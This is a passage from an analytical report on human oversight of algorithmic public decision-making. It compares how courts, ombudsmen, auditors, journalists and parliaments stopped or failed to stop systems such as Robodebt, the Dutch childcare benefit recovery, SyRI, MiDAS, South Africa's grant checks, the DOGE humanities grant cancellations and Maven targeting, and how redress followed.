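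A formal reviewer can still be useful to an agency, because the reviewer's signature shifts blame onto the reviewer. Senior officials choose the software, set the deadline and write the instructions, but a junior official approves the result. When someone discovers an error, the file shows that the junior official accepted it, and people ask why that official was careless. The system keeps producing as many errors as before. Green calls frontline staff scapegoats for choices they had little control over.

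He adds that oversight lets an agency promote an algorithm's strengths while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's public employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

The same reasoning can mislead courts. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it needs to be accurate and fair, whatever discretion the judge has. If the court answered that a score can help in close cases, that would be a reason to check its accuracy first.

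In the humanities case, the government tried to blame the software instead. The Miami Herald's *DOGE slammed by judge for AI use in cutting $100 million* reports McMahon's reply that the government "cannot escape liability for DOGE's work by scapegoating ChatGPT". Scholars who received the notices would have blamed McDonald, whose name was on them, but two agency officials corrected some of them. One, the chief information officer, told a grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

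### Designs that might work better

Green would require an agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, that it improves the decisions people make with it, and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Public approval might be slow and political, but measuring how reviewer and system perform together takes few resources. A trial at the imaginary agency above would have shown that its reviewers were adding errors.

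An agency can also have officials write down their own judgment before they see the system's. Everyone in the West Point test did this, so the test cannot show whether it reduces automation bias. Either way, it leaves a record that would reveal selective adherence by showing how often the system changed an official's mind, in which direction and for whom. But officials must do the whole job before they see the advice, which uses up most of the time the agency hoped to save. An agency could limit the practice to one case in twenty and still collect the data.

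Telling reviewers how well a system has been tested may help those with some training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public changed its answers about equally often in both situations. The labels were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result shows only that cadets listened to the warning. A warning would also have to be true, and agencies that skipped testing have no results to base one on.

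In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) applies a similar idea to US fraud examiners. He runs the Program Integrity Alliance, a non-profit that works on public spending. He argues that leaning on a risk score is a predictable response to pressure, not a personal failing, so pilots and audits should study how examiners use the scores as well as whether the model is accurate. He offers no data on whether this works, but the Dutch case suggests why it might. An accuracy test of the tax authority's model would not have shown that officials were treating a missing signature as grounds for taking back a year's benefit.

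Checking a random sample of finished cases avoids the reviewer's weaknesses, because someone else rechecks each one without a backlog to clear. The sample size needed depends on the type of error. In the imaginary agency from the first section, which had 100,000 claims, 86% of the model's flags were wrong, so an auditor who reopened 50 flagged cases would find about 43 innocent people. Missed fraud is much harder to find, because only 200 of the 94,250 unflagged claims were fraudulent. A sample of 500 would contain about one, and finding ten would mean checking roughly 4,700 files. An agency that wants to protect innocent people should therefore start with flagged cases, where a small audit is enough.

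Even a small audit could have revealed the problem at the Dutch tax authority. Its label of malice or gross negligence turned out to be unjustified in 94% of cases, often perhaps only because officials had recorded no reasons. At that rate, a supervisor who checked 20 files in 2013 would have found about 19 unjustified labels.

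## Which outside checks stopped the systems, and how fast?

When agencies do not look for their own errors, outsiders have to find them. Courts, or lawsuits that governments expected to lose, ended more of these systems than any other outside check, but always after launch.

| System | Launched | Early public warning | Stopped | Who stopped it | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015, at full scale from September 2016 | December 2016, press reports | November 2019 | The government, facing two lawsuits | A$746 million refunded, A$112 million in compensation, a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 |
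| Dutch all-or-nothing recovery of childcare benefit | Late 2000s | 2010, motion in parliament | October 2019 | The Council of State | About €40,400 on average to 43,753 parents by the end of 2025 |
| SyRI, Dutch fraud detection | 2014 | 2014, Council of State's advice | February 2020 | A court in The Hague | None known |
| Michigan's unemployment fraud system | 2013 | 2015, lawsuit | 2015 | The state, facing a lawsuit | Refunds and a US$20 million settlement |
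| South Africa's automated grant checks | 2022 | 2023, lawsuit | Ruled invalid in January 2025, under appeal | Nobody yet | None known |
| US humanities grant cancellations | April 2025 | May 2025, lawsuits | Suspended July 2025, annulled May 2026 | A federal judge | Grants reinstated from June 2026 |
| US targeting with Maven | 2017 | 2018, Google employees' letter | Still in use | Nobody | None known for Minab |

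Where the warning is a lawsuit, people had probably complained earlier, but the delays still differ widely. Robodebt lasted almost three years after the first press reports, and the Dutch rule lasted about nine years after MPs objected to it. A judge suspended the humanities cancellations after less than four months.

### Rulings that settled one case

Australian tribunal members could cancel a debt, but they could not order the department to stop calculating debts the same way. Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, rejected an averaged debt in March 2017 and did so again in other cases that year. The department accepted these decisions but kept averaging other people's income. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions, so not appealing also kept the problem out of public view.

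Losing appeals cost the department little money. If 1,000 of 100,000 recipients appeal and all win, the department gives up 1% of the debts. The tribunal was also less independent than a court, because its members depended on the government for reappointment. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it expired later in 2017, though nobody has established that his rulings were the reason.

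A Federal Court judgment would have been much harder to ignore, but few recipients could afford to seek one. Refunds average slightly less than A$2,000 per person, far below the cost of a federal lawsuit. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took on the cases of Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato. After Masterton sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Amato's case continued. The government abandoned debts based on averaging alone on 19 November 2019, and eight days later the court declared her debt invalid with the government's consent. The lawsuits worked because they made the government ask the Solicitor-General whether such debts were lawful, a question officials had avoided for five years.

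In the Netherlands, Bouwmeester describes how the top court in these cases, the Council of State, consistently overruled lower courts that read the childcare benefit law less strictly. A Rotterdam court tried a more proportionate approach in 2013. The Council of State's strict reading gave the tax authority a legal defence for recovering benefits in full.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed itself in two judgments. It held that the law let the tax authority decide how much to reclaim, and that the authority had to avoid consequences out of proportion to the purpose of its decision. The court reinterpreted the existing law, so it could have protected parents years earlier. Its president conceded in January 2021 that the judges had gone along with the failures of the legislature and the executive for too long. Bouwmeester reports two explanations, that Dutch judges tend to defer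 to parliament and that the Council of State was too close to the government.

### Rulings that covered everyone

A court ruling applies more widely when the claimant challenges the rule instead of one decision made under it. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch agencies combine data on residents and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities used it in a handful of projects, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued over the legislation behind it, so they did not need to find a family that SyRI had harmed.

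In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, even to the judges, and the court counted this against it because nobody could verify how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The ruling came early compared with the childcare benefit cases, since few people had yet been affected, but SyRI had already been used in its first projects.

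South African campaigners also attacked the rules for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government launched in May 2020 for people with no income or other grant. It is now R370 (about US$23) a month. Regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated an automated check of bank accounts and government databases as final. The software could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money received for someone else. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The government had put the target group at about 18.3 million people. These figures suggest that many eligible people went without the grant, but do not show how many of them the software wrongly refused.

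The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared regulations unconstitutional, including those on automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for 25 August 2026. Because South African law normally suspends a ruling during an appeal, the High Court's ruling has not yet stopped the checks or repaired the harm. A person whom the system wrongly refuses still loses about R4,400 a year.

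### The humanities lawsuits

US judges can extend a ruling to people who never sued by certifying them as a class. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) listed several earlier orders that restored humanities grants only to particular recipients, such as researchers at the University of California. On 25 July 2025, the day a court in Washington restored humanities funding to a single professor, Judge Colleen McMahon suspended the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants.

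The scholarly societies sued on 1 May and the Authors Guild on 12 May, within six weeks of the cancellations. McMahon's ruling covered the whole group because the officials had treated everyone alike. The government later argued that a court would have to examine each grant to decide whether it concerned DEI. McMahon answered that this did not matter, because a grant marked as DEI was cancelled whether or not the mark was right. DOGE had saved time by not considering the grants individually, which made it possible to annul all the cancellations at once.

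The July order barred the government from giving the money to anyone else but did not require it to pay the scholars. According to the Authors Guild, the endowment insisted it would release no further money while the case continued.

The government handed over 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. They contained nothing about the criteria for choosing grants, the keyword searches or ChatGPT, and nothing from DOGE. On 18 December 2025, McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that on 13 February 2026, after the government had missed a deadline, she wrote, "Produce the documents now." The government eventually produced about 3,700 more documents, and McMahon found that it had misrepresented the first set as complete.

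The new documents changed the outcome. In July 2025 the judge had thought the plaintiffs unlikely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority. On 7 May 2026, with the emails and spreadsheets in evidence, she ruled for them on that claim too. Some evidence may be permanently lost. The plaintiffs alleged that Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had discussed official business on the messaging app Signal without preserving the messages, and McDonald testified that he had set his messages to delete automatically after a few days.

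McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform every affected recipient. She did not order it to pay, because most claims for money under a US government contract belong in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims. She could avoid that restriction only by annulling the cancellations without enforcing the grants. A recipient whom the endowment still refuses to pay might need a second lawsuit.

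NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), published on 17 June, states that the endowment is reinstating awards because of the court order. This may take several months because NEH has many requests and few staff (NEH, 2026). NEH is not restoring the original dates, since many projects had only a few months left when DOGE cancelled them.

The judgment may not be final. The Constitutional Accountability Center's undated page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes an appeal before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, over whether the cancellations violated the right to equal protection. A separate appeal concerns the closure of the endowment's offices and programmes. McMahon dismissed those claims in July 2025, partly because the plaintiffs could not show the kind of direct injury that a court requires. The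 American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) wrote that this second appeal would be argued on 29 May. So even a strong court may be able to restore grants but not the staff who administered them.

### Ombudsmen, auditors and regulators

An ombudsman investigates complaints for free, which should suit people who cannot afford to sue, but can usually only recommend changes. In 2013 the Dutch National Ombudsman described the harm caused by reclaiming benefits, in 2015 it asked for attention to individual circumstances, and in 2017 it reported on the ruin of hundreds of families. The 2017 report also found that the tax authority took years to handle some objections and obstructed parents who tried to apply again. Bouwmeester writes that for a long time only a few MPs took significant action. The reports gave later investigators an early record of the problem, but did not stop the government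 from reclaiming benefits.

Australia's Ombudsman did some harm because officials misled him and the government used his favourable report to defend Robodebt. A critical report in early 2017 might have ended the scheme more than two years sooner. The Ombudsman had legal power to demand documents, but no opponent of the department took part in his investigation. McMahon also received an incomplete record, but the plaintiffs' lawyers knew what was missing and kept asking for it.

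Auditors can find a weakness before it hurts anyone, but the agency has to act on what they find. US congressional auditors criticised the military's target database in 2020, six years before planners used its outdated entry for the school in Minab. If the Pentagon had fixed the database, the audit would have been a rare example of an outside check preventing harm.

A data protection authority can impose fines as well as make recommendations. The Dutch one fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality. By then the Council of State had already ended the all-or-nothing rule. A fine that one public body pays to the state does not help the parents, although it may make other agencies more careful.

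### Journalists and parliaments

Journalists cannot compel evidence or cancel a debt, but they often reach people who can. Reporting by the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, starting in 2018, helped turn scattered complaints by Dutch parents into a national scandal. In Australia, press stories in December 2016 led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, and ministers responded by attacking critics. The difference may be that Dutch MPs kept asking questions until documents came out, while Australian ministers could cite an official report in their favour.

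Lawsuits can also give journalists evidence. In March 2026 the humanities plaintiffs put videos of officials' testimony on YouTube, and the government asked Judge McMahon to have them removed. She ordered them taken down temporarily, then refused a permanent ban because they showed public officials discussing their public work.

Parliaments have a mixed record because they also make the rules. After the Bulgarian fraud of 2013, the Dutch state secretary for finance warned that a rigid policy could hurt innocent people, but most MPs still asked for tougher measures. Both chambers passed the resulting law unanimously within six months, although the Council of State had warned that the speed could prevent proper scrutiny. When a few MPs later asked for internal documents, the government routinely withheld them as "personal opinions on policy". Parliament investigated effectively only in 2020,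 when a committee could question witnesses under oath. The all-or-nothing rule had already ended by then, so the inquiry counts as repair rather than as a check that stopped the system.

Australia's Royal Commission also came too late to stop the system, but it helped recipients get more money. Lawyers used its evidence that officials had known of the legal problem to reopen the 2020 class action settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original A$112 million in compensation.

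### What the effective checks shared

The table grades each check by what it did for the people the system had already affected.

| Check | Independent of the minister? | Could obtain internal evidence? | Could bind the whole system? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tribunal | Partly | In single cases | No | Repaired single cases |
| Federal Court of Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stopped |
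| Australian Ombudsman, 2017 | Yes | Yes, but officials misled him | No | None |
| Dutch Council of State | Yes | Yes | Yes | None until 2019, then stopped |
| Dutch National Ombudsman | Yes | Yes | No | None at the time |
| Court in The Hague | Yes | Held the state's secrecy against it | Yes | Stopped |
| US judge in the humanities case | Yes | Yes, after repeated orders | Yes | Stopped, partly repaired |
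| Royal Commission | Yes | Yes | No | Helped to repair |
| Dutch parliamentary inquiries | Partly | Yes | No | Helped to repair |
| Journalists | Yes | Only through leaks and requests | No | Helped others to stop |

All four checks that stopped a system were independent, could deal with missing evidence and could bind the whole system. The Council of State had the same advantages in 2012 but still upheld the harsh rule, so these powers are not enough. Judges must also be willing to doubt the government's reading of the law. With only four examples, this pattern is suggestive at best.

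Independence alone explains little about which checks worked, because nearly all the failed ones were independent too. Whether a check could bind the whole system explains more. An agency can respond to a critical report by promising changes and to a lost appeal by refunding the person who appealed, but it cannot keep enforcing a rule that a higher court has annulled for everyone.

The speed of a legal challenge depended largely on who brought it. The humanities scholars belonged to national associations that could hire lawyers within weeks. Robodebt's recipients mostly faced the department alone, each with a debt too small to justify a lawsuit. Class actions spread the cost, but somebody still has to organise them. South Africa's grant applicants had a think tank's support, but their case still took 18 months to reach a first ruling.

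### Redress took longer than stopping

Australia began refunds fairly quickly once it had conceded the point. The department's records showed which debts relied on averaging, so it could identify most victims without hearing from them. Michigan could also recheck its files after its software, MiDAS, accused unemployed people of fraud. The state reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone and found that about 93% of the accusations were wrong. Bouwmeester puts the number of false accusations at 34,000, with demands as high as US$187,000. This higher figure presumably includes cases in which staff also played a part.

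Michigan stopped letting the software make these decisions in 2015, after claimants had sued in federal court. In another case, the state argued for years that claimants had sued too late and could not seek damages. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages, and the US$20 million settlement followed that year. By then, some claimants had lost homes and marriages. Split among 34,000 people, the settlement would come to less than US$600 each.

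Dutch redress has been slower because officials have to reconstruct what happened to each family. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* describes the case of Gerda Deceuninck, who claimed an extra half-hour of childcare in 2010 to make up for claiming too little in an earlier week. The tax office treated this as fraud. Debts and fines eventually reached €170,000, and the authorities placed the couple's two daughters in foster care. The girls were still not home in February 2024, more than four years after the Council of State abandoned the strict rule.

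Dutch News reports that 3,104 children were removed from affected families, about twice the earlier figure, perhaps because the new count covers more years. Of the 722 families that had asked for help, 30 had received more visiting rights and 23 had their children back.

The harm to American scholars was smaller, but money will not undo all of it either. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing about a 1962 temple theft, said the endowment had required her to take a year's leave from her university for a grant that DOGE cancelled before it began. Another scholar lost a fellowship that depended on the endowment's funding. State humanities councils won a ruling in a separate case in Oregon in August 2025. The head of their federation warned that the councils still had no money from Congress and that many had already dismissed staff (NPR, 2025).

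### Why targeting has no equivalent

A family in Minab cannot turn to US courts as the humanities scholars did. US law generally bars damages claims against the government for injuries abroad or from combat, and judges avoid reviewing decisions to attack. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government linked to terrorism. The owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it considered the president's decision to strike a political question that judges should not decide.

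Without a lawsuit, a judge also cannot tell the Pentagon to produce the missing documents, as McMahon told the endowment to do. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the school strike. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because records of how the military chooses targets would help an enemy. A judge or inspector with security clearance could read those records in private, but the victims cannot demand this.

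International bodies are independent but weak. The UN mission could interview witnesses and study the missile fragments, but it had no power to obtain Maven's records. The International Criminal Court would normally have no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Congress has more power because it can subpoena the Pentagon and cut its funding, but the members who sought the inquiry's findings in July 2026 only requested them.

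That leaves the military to judge its own errors. It can make condolence payments, but these are voluntary and are not an admission of liability. Barakat, the Syrian farm worker who lost his arm after Maven detected his vehicle, could bring his claim only to the military that had attacked him, which rejected it.
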